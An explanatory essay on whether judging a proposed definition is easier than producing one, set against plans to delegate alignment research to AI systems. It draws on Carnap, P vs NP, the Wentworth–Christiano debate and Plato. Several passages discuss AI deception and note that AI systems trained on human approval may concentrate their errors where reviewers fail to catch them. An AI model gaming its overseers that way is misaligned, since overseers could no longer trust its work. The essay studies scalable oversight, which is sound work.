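# Is evaluating a proposed definition easier than producing one?

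## What counts as producing and as evaluating a definition

A definition gives the conditions a thing must meet to fall under a term. Philosophers, mathematicians, lawyers and scientists write definitions, and others have to decide whether to accept them. Many people guess that evaluating a definition is easier than producing one, because someone who could never have devised a good definition may still recognize one. Whether it is easier depends a good deal on what the evaluation involves, which can range from checking one awkward case to confirming that the definition is right in every case anyone will ever meet.

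The question has become practical because of plans to hand research over to AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a late stage of automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. At that stage, AI agents invent research paradigms and metrics, and write safety assessments that increasingly rely on concepts unfamiliar to humans. Humans judge the results, much as a funding body judges the results of a grant. If one result is a definition of agency or deception, they must accept or reject a definition they did not write and perhaps could not have written. If they accept a faulty one, a safety test built on it could flag or clear the wrong systems.

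Definitions of deception can be faulted in several ways. The traditional definition is "to cause to believe what is false". According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), critics found this too broad because it includes people who mislead others by accident, so some philosophers require the deceiver to create the false belief on purpose. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) instead draws on the study of deception in animals and counts systems as deceptive if they induce false beliefs "to secure self-beneficial outcomes", a wording that doesn't mention intention. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) challenges definitions based only on a system's words with a thought experiment. A program tosses two fair coins to choose between "will" and "will not" in a statement about trading on insider information and admitting it to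 the user. On average, one run in four says that the program will make the trade and will not admit it, even though nothing in the program is trying to deceive anyone.

### Reporting, sharpening and introducing

Some definitions report how people already use a term. Such a definition must get the term's extension right, meaning everything the term applies to. A counterexample is a case that the definition wrongly includes or wrongly excludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, since somebody else might have held the office first. An evaluator could in principle establish extensional adequacy by surveying the things that exist, but establishing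 intensional adequacy requires thinking about things that may never exist.

Other definitions introduce a concept. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", stipulated to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody used the word before, so the definition can't be wrong about how people use it. An evaluator can only ask whether the concept is coherent and worth having.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a task between reporting a meaning and inventing one, which he called explication: replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for some purpose. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, more exact, fruitful (useful for stating laws or theorems) and, where the other three allow it, simple. He treated all four as matters of degree. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, retells Carnap's usual example, the everyday concept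 of a fish. It suits fishmongers well enough, but biologists replaced it with a concept that excludes whales. Whales would be a counterexample if the new definition were meant to report the older usage, but as an explication it can depart from that usage, and biologists chose to accept the difference. Astronomers made a similar choice in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union required a planet to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto lost its status and the other eight planets kept theirs, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* recounts.

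Mathematics has a cleaner case. Set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. What mathematicians need from ordered pairs is one law:

⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ if and only if x = u and y = v.

A short proof shows that the definition obeys the law. The definition also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of anyone's ordinary notion of a pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count that as an objection, because the definition preserves the function that mattered. The definition is easy to evaluate because mathematicians could state exactly, in advance, what it had to do, which few people who want a definition of deception can do.

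An explication starts from an inexact concept, so it cannot be correct in the way that the answer to a sum is, and several good ones may exist side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement to its entry on Carnap describes two concepts he arrived at when explicating the idea that evidence confirms a hypothesis. In the first, evidence E confirms hypothesis H when the probability of H given E exceeds some fixed threshold. In the second, E confirms H when it raises the probability of H. Evidence that raises a tiny probability to a slightly larger one, still below the threshold, confirms H only in the second sense. Carnap himself did not properly distinguish the two in parts of the first edition of his book on probability, so even the person proposing a definition may not know which concept they are defining.

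Brun would object to calling explications definitions. In Brun's view, an explication often includes a definition but is never identical with one, and a definition that partly reports existing usage and partly stipulates a new one is not a workable compromise. The dispute is mostly about classification, because someone still has to judge whether the new concept serves its purpose, whatever the explication is called.

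AI safety researchers already sharpen concepts in this way. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, calls the everyday notion of deception broad and vague, since it includes even exaggerating one's accomplishments. It distinguishes narrower concepts, such as "strategic deception", which it thinks is much more likely to lead to catastrophe. Someone who objects that strategic deception leaves out idle boasting has mistaken an explication for a report of everyday usage. An evaluator needs to know which kind of definition is being proposed before deciding whether it is a fault that the definition classifies a case oddly.

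### Four tasks that go by one name

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models challenge and repair definitions. One starting definition was "A game is an activity done for fun." A model responded with the case of a professional poker player who is stressed and does not enjoy the game but plays anyway. All five human raters accepted this as a counterexample.

Those raters were checking a claimed defect, which took two judgements: that the professional is playing a game, and that the definition implies otherwise. Neither is hard, though the second leaves a little room for argument. A defender could say that people generally play poker for fun, even if this player doesn't, and that the definition covers kinds of activity rather than particular sittings. More drastically, a defender could keep the definition and reject the verdict that the professional is playing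 a game. Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI alignment, describes philosophers as giving their intuitions about cases real but limited weight, so that a sufficiently attractive principle can sometimes overrule one. Nobody is likely to do that for poker. The verdict is less clear for children's make-believe with no fixed rules, another counterexample in the same experiment. Four of the raters denied that it was a game, and the fifth found it plausible to say that it was.

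Refuting a definition takes more work, because the evaluator starts with only the definition and has to find a defect before showing that it is one. To refute the definition of a game, someone has to think of the poker player, or of a case that fails the other way, such as a swim on a hot afternoon, which is done for fun but is not a game. One good case of either kind is enough, but inventing a case is itself production, so the refuter does some of the work that people usually credit to the proposer.

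To certify a definition is to establish that it has no serious defect. Suppose the proposer accepts the poker player as a counterexample and changes the definition to "an activity done for fun or for money". This now covers the poker player, but it also covers a plumber at work. The proposer can keep revising, but at some point an evaluator has to judge that the definition needs no more changes, and that judgment has to hold for solitaire, war games, games played under duress and games nobody has invented yet. Perhaps no definition would pass. As Drucker and Mahowald note, Wittgenstein argued that games have no common set of necessary and sufficient conditions, only a family resemblance, while Bernard Suits defended a definition of them. Which defects are serious also depends on the definition's purpose. Someone compiling a dictionary can accept a few stray cases that would refute a philosophical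 analysis.

The last task is comparing two candidate definitions, such as "an activity done for fun" and "an activity with rules in which the participants try to win" for "game". The second correctly includes what the poker player does and excludes the swim, but it also wrongly includes lawsuits and excludes ring-a-ring-o'-roses, which nobody wins. Many people would still prefer the second, and they can do so without judging either definition to be correct. They learn only a modest amount from the comparison, because the better of two definitions may still be a bad one.

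Comparing definitions also requires an agreed purpose, and rival definitions often serve different ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) scores published definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) against fixed criteria, in a tradition that goes back to Carnap. Before scoring the definitions, it sorts them by what each treats as the unit of achievement, because two definitions that both use the term "human-level" may be measuring different things. A scoring scheme makes the weights visible but cannot show that they are right, and an evaluator who cares more about exactness than about fit with ordinary usage may reasonably reverse the ranking.

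### What "easier" can mean

Evaluating might take less time than producing, or less skill, or it might go wrong less often. These come apart.

Time is the simplest measure of difficulty to apply and probably the least informative. Checking the poker player takes a few seconds. Certifying a definition has no natural stopping point, so the time it takes mostly depends on when the evaluator runs out of patience or ideas, and a quick verdict may just be careless.

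Extra time does not always make up for a lack of skill. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), imagines a giant team of ordinary crowd workers trying to evaluate a new piece of string theory. They seem badly placed to do it, even if the work is divided into many small parts and they can listen to AI systems debate the relevant points. Definitions vary greatly in how much skill they take to evaluate. Any competent speaker of English can check the case of the poker player, though thinking of it takes some ingenuity, and Suits needed a book to defend a definition of games. In a technical field, even checking a claimed defect in a definition may require years of training, because the evaluator has to understand the case before judging it.

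Errors matter most for the plan to have humans judge what AI systems write, and evidence about speed and skill is little help there. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to say exactly how they know. The worrying tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On these, even a fast, experienced and confident evaluator may be wrong, and consulting more evaluators who share the flaw will not help.

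An evaluator's error rate also depends on who is proposing the definitions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training AI systems on human approval concentrates their remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A philosopher who catches nine in ten of the bad definitions that graduate students propose might do much worse with definitions from a system that has learned which mistakes philosophers miss. Evaluators can also err by rejecting good definitions. Someone who rejects every definition never accepts a bad one, but is useless as an evaluator.

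A person may be able to check a supplied counterexample in less time than it would take them to write a definition, yet find that certifying the repaired definition with few mistakes is no easier than writing one. Whether evaluating is easier also depends on whose effort is being compared. An AI system may take a minute to produce a definition that a committee argues over for a month, but the committee could still be better at judging that definition than at writing its own.

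### Work that only thinking can test

Evaluators avoid much of this difficulty when they can use experiments or proofs, but for many definitions they can use neither. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. At one end are fields where they check whether a number improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Next is what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes physics, biology and mathematics. Evaluators there ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting or how to interpret its result, but they can rely on repeated contact with data or on formal methods such as proof. In conceptual research they can't rely mainly on either, and instead "you think about it, you argue, you come to a view". Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate.

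Whether work counts as conceptual research therefore depends on how people can evaluate it, not on the talent needed to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual achievement, but it does not count, because physicists could evaluate it through its predictions and its mathematics. The discussion beneath *Can we safely automate alignment research?* uses the same test to separate conceptual research from the conceptual thinking that normal science needs all the time. Timing also matters, because observation will eventually show whether a forecast about 2050 was right, but too late for anyone who has to rely on it now.

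Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, and cites the wide and persistent disagreement in such fields. Philosophers agree reasonably well about what counts as good work or a forceful objection, but much less about the answers to the big questions. In the game example, they agree more about whether a counterexample has force than about whether any definition is finally right.

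Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research on alignment include two attempts to formalise agency. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from a division of the world into an agent, which can choose freely among several acts, and an environment. Each way of drawing the division gives a different frame, and the theory supplies tools for working with these frames. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for a test that identifies agents. Roughly, agents are "systems that would adapt their policy" if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would change its prices. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. The rock is also a counterexample to an earlier proposal, which counts a system as an agent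 if an objective allows a compressed description of its behaviour. That proposal considers only what a system actually does, so it would count the rock as an agent because the rock blocks the pipe perfectly.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone swapped the heater for a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, since the designers would have built it differently if they had known of the swap. By the same reasoning, the process that trains an AI system by trial and error counts as an agent, but the trained policy generally does not, because it is frozen and will not adapt. If the definition is meant to report usage, a reader who regards such policies as obvious agents has found a counterexample. If it is an explication, it may be acceptable to exclude them, as the scientific concept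 of fish excludes whales. A mathematician can check Kenton and colleagues' proofs about when their algorithms recover the right model of a system, but whether safety researchers should want a concept of agency that excludes the trained policy is a matter for argument.

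## The argument that checking is easier than finding

The usual reason for expecting evaluation to be easier has nothing to do with definitions in particular. It is an argument about searching:

1. To find a good answer, someone has to search through many candidates.
2. To check an answer, someone has to test only that one.
3. Testing one candidate takes less work than searching through many, so checking is easier than finding.
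4. Definitions are no exception, so judging a proposed definition is easier than producing one.

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, relied on the general claim that evaluating is easier than producing when explaining why OpenAI hoped to automate alignment research. If the claim is true, human researchers can leave the producing to AI systems and spend their time judging the results. Much of the support comes from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Leike's best figures come from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A paper takes its writers perhaps 1,000 hours and its four reviewers about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees choosing at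 random would still agree on about 62% of papers if each rejected three in four. Two committees can also agree on a paper and both be wrong.

Leike named some exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Leike's essay also says that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any piece of conceptual work is real progress, which makes the argument awkward to apply to definitions. Leike replies that doubts of this kind would prove too much, because if nobody could evaluate alignment research more easily than produce it, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else either. By the same reasoning, a philosopher who had found the right definition of knowledge would be unable to persuade colleagues of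 it, but that describes a good deal of philosophy fairly well.

### What P ≠ NP supports

The most precise version of the argument comes from theoretical computer science. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate it with Sudoku. A puzzle can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in seconds.

A smaller example shows why checking can be easier than finding. Suppose someone has to work out whether any of the numbers 14, 21, 27, 35, 46 and 52 add up to exactly 100. Each number can be in or out, so there are 64 possible selections to try. Someone who is given the selection 21, 27 and 52 only has to add it up. Each extra number doubles the number of selections, so a list of 60 numbers has more than a billion billion of them, but checking one selection takes at most 59 additions. There are faster methods than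 trial and error, but nobody has published one that stays fast for every list when the numbers are long.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, which is extra material that lets a computer check the answer in polynomial time. Here the certificate is the selection 21, 27 and 52. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve the problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. The P ≠ NP conjecture is that some problems in NP are not in P.

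Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody had published a proof by late November 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a blog post, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) put the probability that it is true at 96%. Aaronson had lowered the estimate from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow some searches must be, then raised it to 96% when the two companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

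If the conjecture is true, some problems whose solutions are quick to check have no method of finding solutions that is quick in every case, though many individual cases may still be easy. "Quick" is a technical term here, describing how work grows as problems get larger. Basu and Sabin point out that even a proof of P = NP might give no shortcut fast enough to use. The conjecture is therefore little help in predicting whether a committee needs an afternoon or a year to judge a definition of deception.

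Certificates in NP also work only for "yes" answers. No selection from the six numbers adds up to 99, but no single example can prove this the way 21, 27 and 52 prove that 100 is possible. A patient person can check all 64 selections from six numbers, but for long lists, most computer scientists doubt that a short certificate for "no" always exists. Similarly, one counterexample can prove that a definition is faulty, but no single example can prove that a definition has no counterexamples.

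Mathematicians now routinely accept answers they could not have found. Perhaps the best example is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the 372 results, including this proof, that OpenAI released in October 2026. A day later, humans had understood almost none of the proofs, but the Unique Games proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

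Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions as written, but even in mathematics people have to judge whether those definitions capture what mathematicians meant. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, notes that someone can translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the one intended.

### Wentworth's objection

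John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people have drawn the wrong lesson from P and NP. NP contains, roughly speaking, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so anyone who infers from P ≠ NP that checking is generally easier than finding has looked only at problems selected for being easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), Wentworth argues that the conjecture supports a much less impressive claim, that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

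The counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Producing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and then stops will do. But no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose someone has written a checker that is always right. They can then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the checker's answer is "halts", the program runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", the program stops. The checker is wrong about this program, so no checker is always right.

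Several readers complained that the comparison is uneven because it sets producing one program of the producer's choosing against checking all possible programs. A program with no loops, for example, is as easy to check as to write. A commenter on Wentworth's post offered a fairer example, in which both sides deal with a single number. Multiplying two large primes produces a number with exactly two prime factors. Someone who sees only the result has to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two, which is much harder.

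Producing a halting program is easy because the producer can pick an easy one. A proposer could do the same if any term would do, because "a whole number divisible by two" correctly defines an even number. But a proposer asked to define deception cannot define even numbers instead. The halting example therefore shows only that P ≠ NP gives no reason to expect certifying a definition to be easy, since nobody has shown that correct definitions have certificates that can be checked quickly. It leaves open whether certifying a definition of deception is harder than writing a correct one.

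### Sending back unclear work

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long argued for using AI to help people supervise other AI systems, replied beneath the post that most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from experience rather than complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, for example, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. It is also easier for people to tell that software is useful to them than to write it. Christiano thinks these cases matter because they are the everyday situations in which people want to delegate work.

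Christiano also argued that when a proposed answer is hard to check, you can ask for one that is easier to check. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments to check it, and perhaps a philosophical account of what "tall" means, but you can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. They can reject it and ask for another without deciding whether it halts.

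If a proposer defines deception as communication that undermines the hearer's epistemic autonomy, a committee can ask for plainer terms instead of working out what "epistemic autonomy" covers. This is a sensible way to avoid definitions the committee knows it can't judge, but it doesn't help the committee spot the fault in "a game is an activity done for fun", where every word is plain. It also assumes that a clear and good definition is available. If Wittgenstein was right that no single feature is common to all games, the committee could keep sending back definitions of "game" forever.

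### Claims about every case

Wentworth replied that borderline cases were only part of the problem. Checking becomes hard when the checker has to be right about every possible input, and harder still when an adversary is looking for inputs that will fool the checker. Asking the adversary to try again doesn't help much, because its next attempt may have a fault the checker misses.

On this view, the everyday examples are misleading because people mostly delegate what they can easily check, and because nobody expects the checkers to be thorough. Wentworth expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing a problem meant a death sentence. Catching fraud is easier than committing it only if investigators are allowed to miss much of it.

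To define a game is to claim that, for every x, x is a game if and only if x meets the stated conditions. An evaluator who tries twenty activities has tested twenty instances of that claim. The argument's second premise, that checking means testing only one thing, is true of definitions only in the sense that the evaluator has one definition to test. The supply of cases to test it on is unlimited. Errors can escape the evaluator even when the proposer isn't malicious. Bowkis and colleagues observed that, after training on human approval, the mistakes that remain are those that reviewers tend to miss.

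Christiano granted part of this but disputed its importance. If errors were punished by death, nobody would be competent to write papers either, so the thought experiment doesn't show that reviewing is harder. For delegating work to AI, Christiano thinks a meaningful probability of catching fraud is enough. Whether that is also enough for definitions depends on whether a mistake can be corrected later. A research group can drop a faulty definition of agency when somebody finds the fault, but a company that has used a faulty definition of deception to clear an AI system for release may be unable to correct its mistake, so it would want a higher probability of catching the fault beforehand.

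### Faults that someone has pointed out

Checking software for security problems is hard because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw, while a defender has to spread theirs over everything the attacker might have touched. Christiano then changed the human's task from finding flaws to judging reported ones. One AI system writes the code, another looks for flaws, and the human judges only the flaws that the second system reports. Christiano argued that someone who receives a correct report of a security flaw can usually confirm it without much trouble. He challenged Wentworth to produce a piece of software with a vulnerability that people find hard to confirm even after someone has shown it to them.

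With definitions, the human would judge particular counterexamples while someone else searched for them. This works well when a counterexample is as clear as the poker player case.

Wentworth answered that the lack of examples proves little, because people would see few examples of flaws they could not confirm, even if such flaws were common. They would mostly fail to notice the flaws, and if someone did point one out, others would have trouble confirming that it was an example.

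A rough calculation shows when this is right. Suppose that 30% of accepted definitions have a hard-to-spot fault of this kind, and that experts recognise such a fault one time in a hundred. The chance that they would examine 50 definitions and recognise no such fault is then about 86%. If no definitions had such faults, the chance would be 100%, so finding none is only weak evidence against the 30% rate. But if experts recognised the faults half the time, the chance of finding none would be about 3 in 10,000, and finding none would be excellent evidence against that rate.

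The disagreement is therefore about how often people would recognise such faults, and Christiano suggested ways to find out. Hard-to-confirm flaws should come in degrees, so people can look for ones that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. They can also try to construct examples, or work in fields where a flaw can be demonstrated rather than judged by opinion. If Alice reports a vulnerability and nobody follows her reasoning, she can attack the system to show she was right. Christiano had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

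That is decent evidence about code, but it transfers poorly to definitions, because there is usually no equivalent of Alice's attack. If she argues that a definition of deception wrongly includes a certain kind of flattery, and her colleagues don't see it, she can't run a test that shows them the definition fails. Definitions used for technical work can be exceptions. If one allows a contradiction, for instance, someone can derive it. Otherwise, Alice can describe the case more carefully or find a clearer one.

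Wentworth cited the notorious unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that an ordinary juror may be unable to confirm a real flaw in one lawyer's case even when the other lawyer points it out. Another reader replied that juries might go wrong because courts explain the criteria badly or because jurors ignore them. Both problems can also arise when people evaluate definitions. Someone may reject a sound counterexample because nobody told them whether the definition was meant to describe how a word is used or make its meaning more precise. Someone attached to a theory may also reject the counterexample to protect the theory.

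The jury example also shows a gap in Christiano's claim, which concerns *correct* reports of flaws. An evaluator who accepts every reported flaw will confirm all the correct ones but be useless. Jurors hear two lawyers, at least one of whom is wrong, and have to tell which. It therefore has to be easy both to confirm real flaws and to reject spurious ones. Four of Drucker and Mahowald's five raters rejected a spurious flaw when they denied that rule-free make-believe was a game.

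A commenter asked Christiano how, even then, the process would end. An AI system could keep reporting problems as people fixed them, without anyone ever learning that no problems were left. The commenter added that two faults may each be easy to fix alone but very hard to fix together, as when changing the definition to include the poker player also makes it include the plumber. Christiano had left the discussion by then. The most likely answer on Christiano's behalf is that a definition is safer to rely on if it has survived a long and capable search for faults. That is true, but surviving such a search falls well short of certifying that the definition has no faults.

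### What a proposer could hand over

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, defended the computer scientists. P and NP are classes of problems, and a problem can be stated without specifying what form a proof of its answer must take. Wentworth's example did specify the form, because it gave the checker only the program. Kosoy argued that if people may use any reliable system of proof, checking can never be harder than finding. If an algorithm finds proofs, the checker can accept a blank page as the "proof" and run the algorithm, which takes no more computation than finding a proof did. That result is trivial, but the substantial claim behind P ≠ NP is that some problems have a much better system of proof, which makes checking easy while finding stays hard.

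A producer can make checking easier by supplying extra information with the answer. If the producer gives two primes along with their product, the checker can quickly confirm that the product has two prime factors. Similarly, someone who has written a program that halts can say how many steps it takes to stop, and the checker can run it for that many steps.

Applied to definitions, Kosoy's trivial result is that an evaluator who can produce a good definition could write one and compare it with the proposal. This works for a term with one correct extension, if the two definitions are easy to compare. It doesn't work for explications, because several may be good, and two can differ without either being faulty. It also doesn't help someone judge a definition they could not have produced.

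Someone who proposes a definition of the ordered pair can hand the evaluator a short proof that it obeys the law ordered pairs must satisfy. Someone who has tested a definition of deception on forty cases can hand over those cases, which saves the evaluator from inventing them but gives no assurance about any others. Nobody has described a certificate that would show that such a definition is right in all cases. For a claimed defect, the obvious certificate is a counterexample.

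### Goods with unnoticed faults

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) with a different kind of evidence, drawn from household objects such as a keyboard, a water bottle, flip-flops and a refrigerator. Wentworth expects that anyone who researched one of these thoroughly would usually find a flaw that the buyer had not noticed, that made the buyer's life worse, and that would have been worth paying to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have no reason to fix them. One example from the comments is the sore neck that people get from a badly placed screen. They adjust to the angle without thinking, and when their neck hurts hours later they don't connect it with the desk.

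Wentworth concludes that people who delegate alignment research to AI will get research with the same sort of hidden faults, because they don't know what to look for. In the post, Wentworth presents Christiano as believing that checking is generally easy. Some commenters said this was not Christiano's view, and one gave hiring as an example of something Christiano considers hard to judge.

The best reply beneath the post is that it disputes the claim that checking is easy, when the claim at issue is only that checking is easier than producing. A refrigerator with a hidden fault counts against the comparative claim only if building a better refrigerator is easier than noticing the fault, and for nearly everyone it isn't. Another commenter observed that they could tell a pepper grinder grinds pepper without knowing how to make one. Wentworth answered that the properties people can easily check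 are seldom all the ones they need.

Both sides are right about definitions, and which claim matters depends on the decision. A committee choosing between an AI system's definition of deception and one it would write itself needs to know only whether it is better at spotting faults than at avoiding them. If it is, it should use its time to check the system's definition. A committee deciding whether to rely on the definition in a safety test needs to know how many faults it misses, even if it would have made more by writing its own. Some of those faults appear only in use. Evaluators readily notice that a definition is short and handles the standard examples, but they tend to miss how it behaves in odd cases until somebody relies on it there. Wentworth lists a related property of AI systems as hard to verify, which is whether a system's unwritten concept of "human" or "dead" extends to new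 situations as ours does.

The discussion also raised a more basic difficulty for arguments from P and NP. Wentworth imagined a buyer who wants the refrigerator that best serves their long-term values and receives a mathematical proof that a certain model is best. The proof would not help if the buyer couldn't tell whether its assumptions about those values were correct. A reader of the post replied that choosing the refrigerator was not yet a problem in the technical sense, hard or otherwise, because nobody had written down what a right answer would be.

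The same is true of "Is this a correct definition of deception?" Formalising that question would require a test that sorts every possible case into deception or not deception. But such a test would already be a definition, so an evaluator who had it would not need the new one. People can formalise a weaker problem, in which a definition only has to fit a finite list of cases with agreed verdicts. Checking the fit is quick, and learning theorists have results on how hard it is to find a definition that fits. But a definition that fits the list could still be wrong about other cases.

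### The premise that carries the weight

The first premise, about searching, holds loosely for definitions. Proposers usually start from an existing definition and repair it rather than trying definitions at random, but they still discard many attempts, and an evaluator who sees only the last one avoids that work. The premise that checking means testing one thing holds when the evaluator has a particular counterexample to judge. It fails when the evaluator has to certify the definition, because there are always more cases to test, and when the evaluator has to refute it without help, because finding a counterexample also takes a search. Since this premise holds for only some kinds of evaluation, the claim that follows it, "Definitions are no exception," can't be true for all of them.

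The optimistic case therefore needs a narrower claim than the one it started with, namely that competent people can easily tell whether a supposed defect in a definition is real once someone points it out. If so, people can benefit a good deal from a critic who is better than they are at finding faults, whether the critic is a colleague or an AI system. Otherwise the critic won't help much, because people won't be able to tell its real discoveries from its mistakes.

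Experimenters can test this claim by showing evaluators a mixture of real and spurious counterexamples and recording how long they take, how often they agree and, where the right answer is known, how often they are wrong. The claim may well be true of some definitions and false of others. To confirm a counterexample, an evaluator must judge whether the term applies to the case and whether the definition implies that it does, and either judgement can be hard. It is easy to judge whether poker is a game, and harder to judge whether make-believe is. Working out what a definition implies is easy when the definition is "an activity done for fun", but may take an expert days when it is a page of mathematics. An explication requires a further judgement, because its proposer can agree that it departs from ordinary usage and reply, as the biologists did about whales, that it was supposed to.

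## How someone can judge a definition they could not have given

Plato's dialogues suggest that someone can evaluate definitions of a term without being able to produce a correct one. In them, Socrates refutes one definition after another while admitting that he has none of his own. Confirming a counterexample requires judging whether the term applies to a case, so the dialogues also suggest that people can make this judgment without a correct definition.

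### Socrates and Euthyphro

Euthyphro is about to prosecute his own father for murder, and thinks this is the pious thing to do. As Cohen recounts in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*, Socrates wonders whether Euthyphro knows enough about piety to be sure that the prosecution isn't impious, and the two start looking for a definition. Euthyphro begins with an example, prosecuting murderers, but Socrates wants to know what makes all pious acts pious. Euthyphro then defines the pious as what is dear to the gods. Socrates refutes this using only things that Euthyphro already believes:

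1. The gods disagree, so one god may love an act that another hates.
2. According to the definition, that act is both pious and impious.
3. No act is both pious and impious, so the definition is wrong.

None of these steps requires a definition of piety. The last relies on the belief that piety excludes impiety, which someone can hold without being able to say what piety is.

Socrates then repairs the definition himself. In the version given in the introduction to Project Gutenberg's *Euthyphro*, the pious is what all the gods love and the impious is what they all hate. This removes the contradiction, but Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious, and Euthyphro agrees that they do. The acts must then already be pious, so the gods' love can't be what makes them pious. The repaired definition might still cover every pious act and nothing else, in which case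 no counterexample would expose this fault. Similarly, the logician Kurt Gödel later found only one of two definitions of computability convincing, even though both cover exactly the same functions.

In another dialogue, Socrates uses a single case to refute the definition of justice as telling the truth and paying back what one has received. Under that definition, someone who borrowed weapons from a friend must return them even if the friend has since gone mad. Almost everyone agrees that the borrower should not return them, including people who couldn't define justice themselves.

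Someone evaluating a definition can draw on verdicts about particular cases and on general beliefs about the subject. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, finds that Socrates mostly relies on general beliefs. He tests proposals against conditions that he thinks any correct answer must meet, such as that courage must be the same thing in every case. This method can go wrong because the conditions themselves may be false.

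### Meno's question

In Plato's *Meno* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Meno has made countless speeches about virtue, but after talking to Socrates he can't say what it is. He compares Socrates to the torpedo, a fish that numbs anyone who touches it. Socrates answers that he is numb too and doesn't know what virtue is, but is willing to look for it with Meno. Meno asks how anyone can search for a thing without knowing at all what it is. He also asks Socrates, even if he came across it, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?"

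Socrates restates the problem as a dilemma. People can't inquire into what they know, because they have no need to, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for. The restatement leaves out Meno's last question, about recognising the answer, which is the one that matters to an evaluator. Put as an argument, it runs:

1. To recognise a correct definition of virtue, you have to know what virtue is.
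2. To know what virtue is, you have to be able to define it.
3. So nobody can recognise a correct definition of virtue unless they can already define it.

If this is right, a committee that can't define deception has no business judging an AI system's definition of it.

The conclusion does hold for some terms. The teaching text *Meno's Paradox* gives the example of a chiliagon. Someone with no idea what one is can't tell whether to define it as a polygon with 1,000 angles or 1,001. But Meno is not in that position with virtue, which he has been discussing for years. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates said he knew "absolutely nothing at all" about virtue, and a note in the MIT OpenCourseWare edition suggests that this strong phrase hints at the question of whether knowing is all or nothing. If people can know something about virtue without being able to define it, the second premise is false.

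Socrates sometimes seems to hold that you can't know that something is an example of a thing unless you know what that thing is. This principle, which scholars call the priority of definition, would rescue the premise. In the *Hippias Major*, an imagined critic asks Socrates how he will know whether someone has spoken beautifully when he doesn't know what the beautiful is. On this principle, nobody without a definition of justice could know that returning the weapons would be wrong.

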